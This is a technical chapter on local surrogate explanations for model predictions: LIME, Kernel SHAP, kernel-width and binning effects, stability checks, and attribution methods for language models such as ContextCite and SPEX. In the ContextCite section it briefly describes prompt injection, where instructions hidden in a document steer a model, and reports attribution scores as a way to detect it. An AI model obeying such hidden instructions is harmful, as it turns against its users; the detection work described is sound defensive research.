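Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model really uses by applying it to models whose features were known. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, limiting both kinds of model to at most ten words per prediction. They then used LIME to pick ten words and checked how many of the words the model had used were among them. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of these words for both models and both datasets. A simpler method, which removes the most influential word at each step, did much worse on decision trees because removing a single word often doesn't affect the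 prediction.

This test is easier than it sounds. LIME could always list ten words and no prediction used more than ten, so listing an irrelevant word did not lower its score. The score also does not depend on the size or sign of the coefficients, so the explanation of "not bad" would get full marks.

Two further experiments used simulated users. In one, the researchers declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and checked whether each explanation revealed which predictions depended on them. LIME did better than the three other methods for every classifier on both datasets. In the other, the simulated user chose between two random forests that were almost equally accurate on validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on test data. The worse forest relied more on artificial features that predicted the class only in the training and validation data. LIME helped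 to identify the better forest, and when the user saw only a few explanations, those selected by SP-LIME were much more useful than a random selection.

The first experiment with people used the newsgroup posts on Christianity and atheism. One classifier was trained on the original posts, and another on posts with many of the misleading words removed. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about the two subjects that the researchers had collected separately (57.3% against 69.0%). For each combination of explanation and selection methods, 100 workers recruited online saw six explanations of six words each and judged which classifier would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly with every explanation method, and those who saw LIME explanations selected by SP-LIME did best.

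Other workers tried to repair the worse classifier by marking words to delete. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes of work in total, the retrained classifiers were more accurate on the websites. None of the workers had seen the websites or needed to know any machine learning.

In the best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. As intended, it learned to recognise snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labelled one husky in snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing LIME's explanations.

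| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is large enough to be convincing despite the small sample, and highlighted patches of an image can show this kind of fault. The drop in trust is harder to interpret. The study had no group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations or that judged a good classifier, so explanations might have lowered trust in any model. The newsgroup study is better evidence that people can use explanations to tell a good model from a bad one.

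These results all date from 2016 and mostly show that LIME can help people notice when a model relies on the wrong features. Later work has been more critical of how closely the formula matches $f$. Knab and colleagues sort the problems that researchers have reported since into five groups: explanations that are not local enough, low fidelity, poor readability, instability, and slowness.

### Kernel SHAP

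LIME's weights are a reasonable guess, and other weights would give other coefficients. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked whether any choice of weights could be justified from first principles. They considered all explanations of the form

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\phi_1z'_1+\dots+\phi_Mz'_M,$$

where $M$ is the number of parts, such as words, and required three properties. The first is local accuracy, which means that $g$ must equal $f$ exactly for the case being explained. (In the terms used here, this is perfect fidelity at one input.) The second is missingness: a part that is absent from the original case gets a coefficient of zero. The third is consistency. If the model changes so that a part has at least as large an effect as before, whatever other parts are present, its coefficient must not fall.

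The Shapley values are the only coefficients with all three properties. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that part is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the parts one at a time.

Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's own regression produces these values if the complexity penalty is zero and the weight of a query is

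$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)},$$

where $k$ is the number of parts still present. They called this version Kernel SHAP. For an input with ten words, its weights compare with LIME's default text weights as follows. The two columns have different scales, so only the ratios within a column matter.

| Words kept | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | infinite |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
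| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | infinite |

An infinite weight forces the surrogate to match $f$ exactly at that point. The intercept therefore equals the output with every part missing, and the coefficients add up to the actual prediction minus that output. When only some parts are missing, the weights are symmetric, so a copy with one word left counts as much as a copy with one word missing, although the first hardly resembles the original. Kernel SHAP is local only in that every query mixes parts of the case with missing parts, and it does not favour queries close to the case.

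When there are many parts, there are too many versions to query them all, so the analyst takes a sample. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that drawing versions uniformly and weighting them by this formula is equivalent in principle to drawing them in proportion to the formula and weighting them equally. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, the regression reached the same precision with fewer queries than the older method of sampling random orders.

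For "not bad", the output with no words is 0.3, so $\phi_0=0.3$. The two coefficients must add up to 0.6, and since the words play identical roles, each gets 0.3:

$$g(z')=0.3+0.3\,z'_{\text{not}}+0.3\,z'_{\text{bad}}.$$

This surrogate correctly predicts 0.9 for the full review, where LIME's gave 0.83. But when one word is missing, it predicts 0.6 instead of the true 0.3. Under the weights from the earlier example, its R-squared is 0.55, compared with 0.80 for LIME's formula. The guarantees determine how to divide the prediction among the words, but they don't make the surrogate match $f$ more closely on nearby inputs or show that the words affect the output only together.

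The methods differ most when effects are not additive. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had already warned that LIME's usual kernel and the Shapley kernel divide such effects quite differently. One of the models in Lundberg and Lee's user studies gives a patient a sickness score of 5 for either fever or cough alone, 2 for both, and 0 for neither. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1. A LIME-style fit that halves the weight for every missing symptom would give each symptom −0.33, as if each symptom lowered the sickness score.

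Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit for the score of 2 between the symptoms. Another 52 people divided a profit of $5 among three men. The profit was set by the highest of the men's individual scores, which were 5, 4 and 0, so the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. The most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods. However, people who divide up a total naturally give answers that add up to it, and only SHAP guarantees this for every model. The studies support SHAP as a way of sharing credit, but they don't test whether it helps anyone predict what a model will do.

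In tabular data, each missing feature needs a value before $f$ can run. SHAP is defined using the average output over the values that the missing features tend to have given the known ones. The distribution of these values is hard to estimate, so Kernel SHAP usually treats the features as independent and fills in the missing values from other records. The filled-in records can again describe applicants who don't exist. Garreau and von Luxburg note that Kernel SHAP also differs from LIME in not dividing the features into bands.

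For the refused applicant, with income and history independent, the average scores are:

| Known features | Average score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| income = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| history = −0.8 | 0 |
| both | −0.3 |

Adding income first changes the score by +0.5, and adding it second changes it by −0.3, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.1. Adding history first changes the score by 0, and adding it second changes it by −0.8, so its Shapley value is −0.4. The two values add up to the score of −0.3.

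At the same point, the slopes of $f$ are −0.6 for income and +1.0 for history. Both signs are the opposite of SHAP's because SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant, while the slopes describe how $f$ would change if the applicant's own figures changed slightly. History has a negative SHAP value because the applicant's short history counts against them, and a positive slope because a longer one would help. The +0.1 for income is easy to misread as a reason to earn more, but the negative slope means that a slightly higher income would lower $f$.

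## Choosing the neighbourhood and checking stability

The kernel width decides which queries count as near the case, and nothing in LIME's objective determines what it should be. The review "not bad" shows how much depends on it. When each missing word halved a query's weight, both words had a coefficient of 0.4 and R-squared was 0.80. If all four versions count equally, each coefficient falls to 0.3, the simple average of the word's two effects (0.6 and 0):

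$$g(z')=0.15+0.3\,z'_{\text{not}}+0.3\,z'_{\text{bad}}.$$

R-squared falls to 0.67. If each missing word instead cuts the weight by 90%, the coefficients rise to 0.55 and R-squared to 0.95. All three surrogates are correct least-squares fits to the same model. The last one predicts a probability of −0.20 for the empty review, but this mistake barely affects R-squared because the empty review has a weight of only 0.01.

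### Kernels that are too wide or too narrow

For the refused credit applicant at (0.5, −0.8), suppose the analyst spreads queries evenly over all combinations of income and history and gives each one the weight

$$\pi=e^{-D^2/(2\nu^2)},$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width. LIME's software uses this form. The formula in the 2016 paper has no 2, so it needs a width 1.41 times larger to give the same weights. With unlimited queries, the coefficient on income is 1 plus twice the weighted average history, and the coefficient on history is twice the weighted average income.

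| Kernel width | Coefficient on income | Coefficient on history | Weighted R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.59 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.43 |

As the kernel widens, the weighted average applicant moves from the refused applicant towards the middle of the square, and the surrogate increasingly describes applicants unlike the refused one. The income coefficient changes sign at a width of about 0.53. At a width of 1, the local surrogate fits its own neighbourhood worse than the global surrogate fits the whole square.

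A narrow kernel wastes queries. At a width of 0.1, 5,000 queries carry about as much information as 150 equally weighted ones. That is enough for this formula because it is nearly linear at that scale, so the income coefficient would vary by only about 0.01 between fits. But with five features instead of two, the same width would leave the equivalent of about one query. Random forests cause a different problem because their outputs change in steps. If the neighbourhood is smaller than a step, every query in it returns the same number and all the coefficients are zero.

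### What bands do to a linear model

By default, tabular LIME converts numbers into bands before fitting the surrogate, which makes the effect of the width harder to predict. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the coefficients exactly for a linear black box,

$$f(x)=b+a_1x_1+\dots+a_dx_d.$$

They assume that each feature is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the queries follow the same distribution. LIME cuts each feature into its usual four bands, and the surrogate sees only whether the query falls in the same band as the case. With the weights given above and unlimited queries, the coefficients are

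$$\beta_j=\frac{-a_j\,\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)}.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the weighted share of queries inside the case's band, and $\theta_j$ depends on the difference in height between the weighted bell curve at the band's upper and lower edges. The formula is easier to understand in an equivalent form:

$$\beta_j=a_j\,(m_j^{\text{in}}-m_j^{\text{out}}),$$

where the two $m$ terms are the weighted averages of feature $j$ inside and outside the band.

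Each coefficient is therefore proportional to the slope $a_j$, but the multiplier differs between features. Garreau and von Luxburg tested the formula $10x_1-10x_2$ with eight other features that had no effect. The coefficients were about 11.4 for $x_1$ and −4.1 for $x_2$, although the two slopes are equally steep. They conclude that users should not read much into the size of a coefficient.

The multiplier can also be zero or negative. Suppose $f$ returns the value of one feature, so its slope is 1 everywhere. The feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the case has the value 0.5, which puts it in the band from 0 to 0.67. With a very wide kernel, the coefficient is 0.43, because three quarters of the data lie outside the band and most of those values are lower. The coefficient falls to 0.13 at a width of 1 and to −0.27 at a width of 0.3. It is negative at 0.3 because the closest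 values outside the band are those just above 0.67, so being inside the band goes with a lower output.

Somewhere in between, the two averages must be equal and the feature disappears from the explanation. This happens when

$$\nu^2=\sigma^2\,\frac{2\xi_j-q_j^--q_j^+}{q_j^-+q_j^+-2\mu},$$

where $\xi_j$ is the case's value and $q_j^-$ and $q_j^+$ are the edges of its band. The right-hand side is positive if the case lies further from the mean than the middle of its band does. In the example, the critical width is 0.69. Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same effect with $10x_1-10x_2$ by reducing the width from 1 to 0.53. The coefficient on $x_2$ vanished while the one on $x_1$ did not, so the kernel wasn't simply too narrow to detect anything.

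Bands also prevent the surrogate from matching $f$ at the case itself. The surrogate gives the same prediction for every query that shares all the case's bands. For a linear $f$, that prediction is the weighted average output over those queries. In the one-feature example at a width of 0.69, the surrogate predicts 0.34 for a case whose true output is 0.5. Using more queries would make the estimate of 0.34 more precise but wouldn't move it towards 0.5.

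### The software's own weights

LIME's software measures distance differently from the 2020 analysis, using the number of features whose band differs from the case's band as $D^2$. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg extended the theory to these weights and to any $f$ with bounded outputs. With enough queries, the coefficients still settle on fixed, calculable values, and a small change to $f$ changes them only by a limited amount.

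The values depend only on which bands the case falls in, so all cases in the same bands get the same explanation. Cases on either side of a band edge may get very different explanations. The refused applicant's income of 0.5 is at the top edge of its band. At the software's default width, the income coefficient is 0.27 for this applicant and 0.82 for one with the same history and an income of 0.51, though their scores are nearly the same, at −0.300 and −0.306.

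If $f$ is linear, the kernel width does not affect the coefficients. Each coefficient equals the feature's slope times the difference between the feature's average value in the case's band and its average across the other bands. The number of bands can still make a coefficient vanish. Garreau and von Luxburg used training data spread evenly from −10 to 10 and a case near the middle. LIME recovered the features with four bands, but with five all the coefficients were close to zero, because the case fell in the central band, whose average matches that of the other four.

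For other models, the kernel width matters. In a test on wine data, the coefficient on one feature changed sign as the kernel widened, and all the coefficients shrank to zero as the width approached zero. The ridge penalty in the software probably caused the shrinkage, since it dominates once nearly all the weights are tiny. In the formula for a linear $f$ without a penalty, the coefficients do not shrink.

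With a very wide kernel and $p$ bands per feature, the coefficients become

$$\beta_j=\frac{p}{p-1}\Big(E[f\mid\text{feature } j\text{ is in the case's band}]-E[f]\Big).$$

For the refused applicant, this gives 0.33 for income and 0 for history. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels because the coefficients are then more predictable, and consider the default satisfactory. But the formula averages over the whole query distribution, so it describes a local effect only if the effect is the same everywhere.

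Published descriptions give different defaults. The table compares them for ten features and gives the weight of a query that differs from the case in all ten, the maximum possible distance.

| Stated default for $d$ features | Where | Width for ten features | Weight of the furthest query |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.75d$ | *Explaining the Explainer* | 7.50 | 0.91 |
| $\sqrt d$ | SLDS LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*, for the R version | 3.16 | 0.61 |
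| $\sqrt{0.75d}$ | *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* | 2.74 | 0.51 |
| $0.75\sqrt d$ | *Beyond Linear Surrogates* | 2.37 | 0.41 |

The Python code, which Hugging Face's *lime tabular* copies, uses a kernel width of $0.75\sqrt d$ for $d$ features. With this default, the furthest query has a weight of 0.41 whatever the number of features. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* says this width, which exceeds 1 for two or more features, is too large to be truly local. Analysts should set the width explicitly and report it, along with the form of the kernel.

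### Why explanations vary

Two explanations may differ because of the random choice of queries, the settings, or a real difference in how $f$ treats the two cases. Using more queries reduces only the variation caused by random choice.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tried to separate these causes. They generated data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide it into six regions. Within each region, three features were supposed to determine the class. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one case from each region, and recorded the top three features each time. LIME mostly picked the features that divided the regions and often missed those that mattered within them. For one case, they made the sampling ten times narrower, and LIME then found the right local features. With gradient boosting instead of a random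 forest, the narrower sampling helped, but one of the dividing features still appeared. The paper's labelling rule, as printed, appears to put every case in the same class, so its description of the data is probably incomplete.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 50 runs for each of two defendants, LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age. The researchers took this consistency as a reason to trust the explanations. Their results on artificial data suggest more caution, since LIME can repeatedly select features that matter globally and miss those that matter locally.

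Real differences between explanations of similar cases are easy to mistake for instability. In the credit example, the slope for income is −0.1 at a history of −0.55 and +0.1 at −0.45, so the explanations for two such applicants should give income opposite signs. Some evaluations reward similar explanations for neighbouring cases, a property that *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* calls regularity. A surrogate that omitted the reversal would score better on that measure than an accurate one.

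### Checking an explanation

An analyst can check a local surrogate with a few repeated fits:

1. Fit it at least 20 times with new random queries, and record the range, sign and rank of each coefficient.
2. If the signs or ranks vary, increase the number of queries. The spread falls with the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many.
3. Repeat the fits at several widths, including some well below the default. For banded features, also change the number of bands or turn them off.
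4. Where the sign depends on the width, change that feature slightly in the case itself and query $f$ directly.
5. Report the ranges, the widths and R-squared alongside the coefficients.

For the refused applicant, LIME's default settings would pass the first check. With 5,000 queries, the income coefficient would usually fall between 0.23 and 0.31, and the history coefficient between −0.10 and −0.02. Income would rank first, with a positive coefficient, in nearly every fit. The problem appears only when the analyst changes the width. The values below assume unlimited queries and no ridge penalty.

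| Kernel width | Income above 0 and up to 0.5 | History −0.5 or below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.16 | −0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | −0.31 |
| 1.06 (default) | 0.27 | −0.06 |
| very wide | 0.33 | 0 |

With 5,000 queries, the software's ridge penalty would shrink the coefficients at a width of 0.3 by about a fifth. Querying the model directly settles the sign of income's effect, since a slightly higher income lowers this applicant's score. The R-squared of only about 0.03 at the default width would also have been a warning. The analyst could report that a short history counts against this applicant at every width except the very widest, and that income seems to help only when the comparison includes people with much longer histories.

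Theoretical guarantees can't replace repeated fits because they are far too cautious. For two features, four bands and outputs between −1 and 1, the theorem in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* would require about $10^{16}$ queries for 95% confidence that the coefficients are within 0.1 of their limit. The bounds are more useful for showing what makes convergence harder. Garreau and Mardaoui's bound for images contains the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$, which grows about 160,000-fold when the width $\nu$ falls from 1 to 0.5. A bound by Tan and colleagues has the same kind of factor and another that grows 16-fold with every added feature.

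### Testing for sampling error

*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) replaces the fixed number of queries with a hypothesis test that determines how many are needed for a stable explanation. The test relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that an average over many random queries roughly follows a bell curve across repetitions, and that the curve narrows as the number of queries grows.

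The same reasoning can show whether a ranking is reliable. Suppose that after 1,000 queries, one feature's score is 0.02 higher than another's, and the standard error of the difference is also 0.02. This lead could easily be chance. To be significant at the usual 5% level, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors. If the lead stays at 0.02, that takes $1.96^2=3.84$ times as many queries, or about 3,800. If the features are tied, like the two words in "not bad", no number of queries will produce a meaningful order. The analyst should therefore set a maximum number of queries and report a tie if the lead is still not significant when they reach it.

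*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) introduced BayesLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME, and a similar version of Kernel SHAP. BayesLIME gives each coefficient a credible interval, a range that contains it with a stated probability such as 95%. This interval is more informative than a single coefficient, especially when it includes zero. BayesLIME also uses its uncertainty to estimate how many queries it needs and to choose queries that make the estimates converge faster.

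Both methods address only the variation caused by random queries at a chosen width. For the refused applicant at the default width, an interval for income of about 0.23 to 0.31 would correctly describe the sampling error, but would exclude the negative values that appear closer to the case. Removing the randomness doesn't help either. DLIME, for example, chooses its queries by clustering the data and always returns the same explanation, but fixing the software's random seed could give the same consistency. OptiLIME searches for a width that balances fit and stability, but the analyst still has to decide whether the chosen neighbourhood suits the question.

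### Curved local surrogates

If a linear surrogate fits badly at the neighbourhood width that matters, the analyst can use a more flexible one. HF-LIME, the method in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, uses multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS). These combine hinge functions such as $\max(0, x-t)$, which is zero up to a knot $t$ and then rises linearly. Products of hinges can express interactions. HF-LIME also draws its queries directly from a ball around the case, instead of drawing them everywhere and giving most of them little weight. An earlier method, LEMON, uses the same sampling with a linear surrogate, so comparing LEMON with HF-LIME isolates the effect of the hinges.

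*Beyond Linear Surrogates* tested the three methods on five datasets, three kinds of black box and six kernel widths. The table gives the root mean squared difference between the surrogate's probabilities and those of $f$ on credit data with 15 features. Lower values are better.

| Black box | Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
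| Random forest | 1.0 | 0.169 | 0.150 | 0.074 |
| Random forest | 2.9 (default) | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 |
| Neural network | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Neural network | 1.0 | 0.269 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
| Neural network | 2.9 (default) | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |

Across all the tests, HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. The comparison with LIME unfairly favours HF-LIME, because the test inputs came from the same kind of ball that HF-LIME and LEMON use for fitting. LIME's error was 0.650, whereas always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. The comparison with LEMON is fairer, and HF-LIME's advantage there depends on the black box. On the credit data, hinges roughly halved the error for the random forest at a width of 1 but reduced it by only 6% for the neural network. HF-LIME was slightly worse than LEMON in a few cases, such as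 the neural network for breast cancer at the default width (0.287 against 0.228).

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear surrogate with a tree. The method grows an ordinary decision tree on the local queries, then softens the splits so that an input near a threshold goes partly down both branches. Finally, gradient descent adjusts all the splits and leaves together. The black box was a neural network with four hidden layers. Fidelity below is R-squared on queries around each case, and stability is the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated fits.

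| Dataset | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, ordinary tree | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
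| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had the highest fidelity on seven of the eight datasets, and the linear surrogate had the highest on Ames housing. On California housing, an ordinary tree already achieved most of the improvement. Stability fell most on the digits data. The paper suggests that more variation between runs could raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but a user who sees only one run can't tell whether it produced that explanation. Cosine similarity is also a lenient measure. Two fits with coefficients of (0.27, −0.06) and (0.27, 0.02) have a similarity of 0.96, although the second coefficient changes sign.

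Both methods make the surrogate harder to read. A linear surrogate has one number per feature, while a hinge surrogate has a knot and a slope for each piece, and the reader must work out which pieces apply to the case. HF-LIME summarises the pieces by combining the coefficients of all the hinges that involve a feature, which can mislead. For example, if $f(x)=|x|$, the hinges on either side of zero both have a coefficient of 1. These add up to 2, but the slope of $f$ is −1 below zero and 1 above it.

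The experiments with the neural tree used very soft splits. For features scaled from 0 to 1, an input 0.2 above a threshold activates the split at only 0.20, compared with 1 for a hard split, so many leaves contribute to the prediction. The tree's advocates argue that a user can still follow a path from the root to a leaf, but the rule along that path describes only part of the calculation. Neither paper tests whether people can use these explanations to predict what the black box will do. If an ordinary tree or a linear surrogate at a narrower width fits nearly as well, it is the better choice for a human reader.

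## Surrogates for language models

A local surrogate needs a number to approximate, a list of input parts to remove, and usually a few thousand queries. All of these are harder to get when $f$ is a large language model. Its output is text rather than a number, its input can contain thousands of words, and each query means running a network with billions of weights over all of them. The parts of the input also interact, since answering a question may require combining facts from two different documents.

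To get a number for the surrogate to predict, analysts usually keep the model's original answer and measure how probable it remains after they change the input. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This takes one pass through the model and doesn't require generating new text, but analysts need access to the token probabilities. The surrogate can then show which parts of the input made the original answer likely, but not what the model would have written if the input were different.

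### Deleting sentences from the context

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, used a linear surrogate to find the parts of the context that led a model to its answer. The context is the material a model receives along with a question, such as news articles or search results. Their method resembles LIME for text, with sentences in place of words:

1. Split the context into sentences and make random copies of it, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
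2. Run the model on each copy and record the probability $p$ of the original answer.
3. Convert each probability to log-odds.
4. Fit a Lasso to the log-odds with one on-off variable per sentence, and use the coefficients as scores.

A coefficient of 2 means that, in the fitted formula, keeping the sentence multiplies the odds of the answer by about 7.4. For long answers, the log-odds nearly equal the log-probability. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of 0.012, which gives log-odds of −4.45 and a log-probability of −4.46. To explain one statement in a longer answer, the analyst uses the probability of that statement given the text before it.

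In one example, 32 queries were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary least squares can't determine 99 numbers from 32 results, but the Lasso can do well if most of the coefficients are zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this assumption by counting the sentences whose removal changed the answer's probability by a factor of two or more. They found few, even in long contexts, both when the model summarised news and when it answered questions. With few queries, the Lasso also predicted the effect of unseen deletions better than least squares.

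For each unseen deletion, they add up the coefficients of the remaining sentences. Their main fidelity score is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. They tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 queries, it matched or beat every alternative they compared it with, including attention weights and deleting one sentence at a time. But a rank correlation does not measure the size of the effects, so a surrogate whose predicted changes were all ten times too large would get the same score.

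The scores identify the sentences that caused an answer, whether or not those sentences support it. If the model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, that sentence should have a high score, even though a search for supporting evidence might find nothing. This makes the method useful for detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model reads. In tests of successful attacks, the injected text had the highest score more than 95% of the time.

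A single injected instruction is an easy case for a linear formula. Suppose instead that two sentences both state the answer. The log-odds are 0 if at least one of them remains and −4 if both are gone. With every combination equally likely, the best linear surrogate is

$$g=-3+2v_1+2v_2,$$

where $v$ is 1 if the sentence is present and 0 if it is missing. A reader would expect the log-odds to fall by 2 after deleting one sentence from the full context, when in fact nothing would change. Deleting one sentence at a time gives the opposite impression, that neither sentence matters.

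The random copies are also far from the original. With 98 sentences, about 95% of the copies keep between 39 and 59 sentences, so the surrogate describes how the model behaves when roughly half the context is missing. Using it to predict the effect of deleting one sentence from the full context is an extrapolation.

### Formulas with interactions

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Linear methods treat "never" and "fails" as two separate positive words, so the surrogate needs a term for the pair, as with "not bad".

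Suppose $s$ is +1 if a word is present and −1 if a placeholder has replaced it. Any function of the words' presence can be written exactly as a sum of products of these signs, called its Fourier transform. For the two-word review "not bad", which the classifier scores at 0.9 if both words are present and 0.3 otherwise, the sum is

$$f=0.45+0.15\,s_{\text{not}}+0.15\,s_{\text{bad}}+0.15\,s_{\text{not}}s_{\text{bad}}.$$

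If every version is equally likely, the products are uncorrelated, and R-squared is the share of the sum of squared coefficients (excluding the constant) that the surrogate keeps. The unweighted linear surrogate for "not bad" dropped the last term and kept two thirds of that sum, so its R-squared was 0.67.

The difficulty is again the number of possible terms, since a text of 100 words has about 75 million sets of five. SPEX avoids listing them by assuming that only a small number of terms matter and that each involves few words, typically no more than five. It then finds the important terms in three steps:

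1. **Grouping.** SPEX runs the model on 256 carefully chosen versions of the text. Their outputs yield 256 sums, each of which adds up the coefficients of a different group of terms. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient.
2. **Identification.** SPEX repeats the queries after switching a chosen set of words, so that present words become missing and missing words become present. A term's coefficient changes sign if the set contains an odd number of the term's words. Each repetition therefore answers a yes-or-no question about which words are in the term. The sets come from an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from noisy signals, so a few wrong answers do no harm.
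3. **Subtraction.** SPEX subtracts each identified term from the other sums that include it. This may leave another term alone in its group, and the search continues until it finds nothing new.

The procedure uses three different groupings. An input with 93 to 215 parts needs 41 rounds of 256 queries for each grouping, or $3\times256\times41=31{,}488$ queries in total. An input with 974 to 1,992 parts needs 43,008 queries, only about a third more for roughly ten times as many parts. But even the smaller total is almost 1,000 times the 32 queries in the ContextCite example.

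### What the extra terms gain

Kang and colleagues measured R-squared on 10,000 random versions of each input. The small model DistilBERT classified the film reviews. Llama-3.2-3B answered questions from DROP, which require arithmetic or counting, and from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The "all pairs" column is for a regression with a term for every part and every pair of parts.

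| Task and length | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | not feasible |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 | not feasible |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | not feasible |

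SPEX was more faithful than the linear surrogates throughout, by 0.05 to 0.29. For short inputs, listing all the pairs worked about as well, but SPEX still works when there are too many pairs to list. On question answering, its surrogates left 37% to 52% of the variance unexplained in these rows, so even with interactions they only roughly approximate the model.

SHAP's very low scores are less alarming than they look, because matching the model exactly on the full and empty inputs helps little in a test where about half the words are missing.

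Interactions can suggest explanations that single-word scores miss. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction between both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. For a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, SPEX assigned negative effects to many words in the last sentence, which was about stretching and irrelevant to the puzzle. Deleting that sentence tested the surrogate's explanation directly, and accuracy rose from 11.8% to 20.8%.

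Another test used HotpotQA's human labels, which mark the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than other interaction methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison because the labels are a flat list, whereas SPEX returns combinations. It also notes that SPEX has been tested on only a few datasets. Agreement with human labels is weak evidence of fidelity, since the model may not use the sentences that people would.

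### Using trees to find the interactions

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of queries by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If a set of three words matters, some of the pairs and single words within it usually matter too. To test this, they listed the most important terms for 20 inputs, removed one part at a time from each term, and counted how often the smaller term was also on the list. It was there more than 80% of the time, both for film reviews and for matching images with captions.

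Decision trees are good at finding interactions. In the credit score $x_1+2x_1x_2$, for example, CART found the interaction after its first cut on income. But if the score were only $2x_1x_2$, no first cut would improve the fit, and a greedy program's choice between the two features would be arbitrary.

ProxySPEX queries the language model on random versions of the input and fits gradient-boosted trees, which sum the predictions of many small trees, to the results. It converts the trees exactly into a Fourier sum, keeps the largest coefficients (about 200 in the examples tested), and can refit them to the original queries. On film reviews and captions, it matched the fidelity of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries, but was only roughly three to five times faster.

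ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful on average than a Lasso, the kind of surrogate that ContextCite uses. It also kept improving with more queries after the Lasso had stopped. However, the comparison used at least $2n\log_2 n$ queries for $n$ parts, which is about 1,300 for 98 sentences, or 40 times as many as in the ContextCite example. The results therefore don't show that interactions are worth including when the analyst can make only a few dozen queries.

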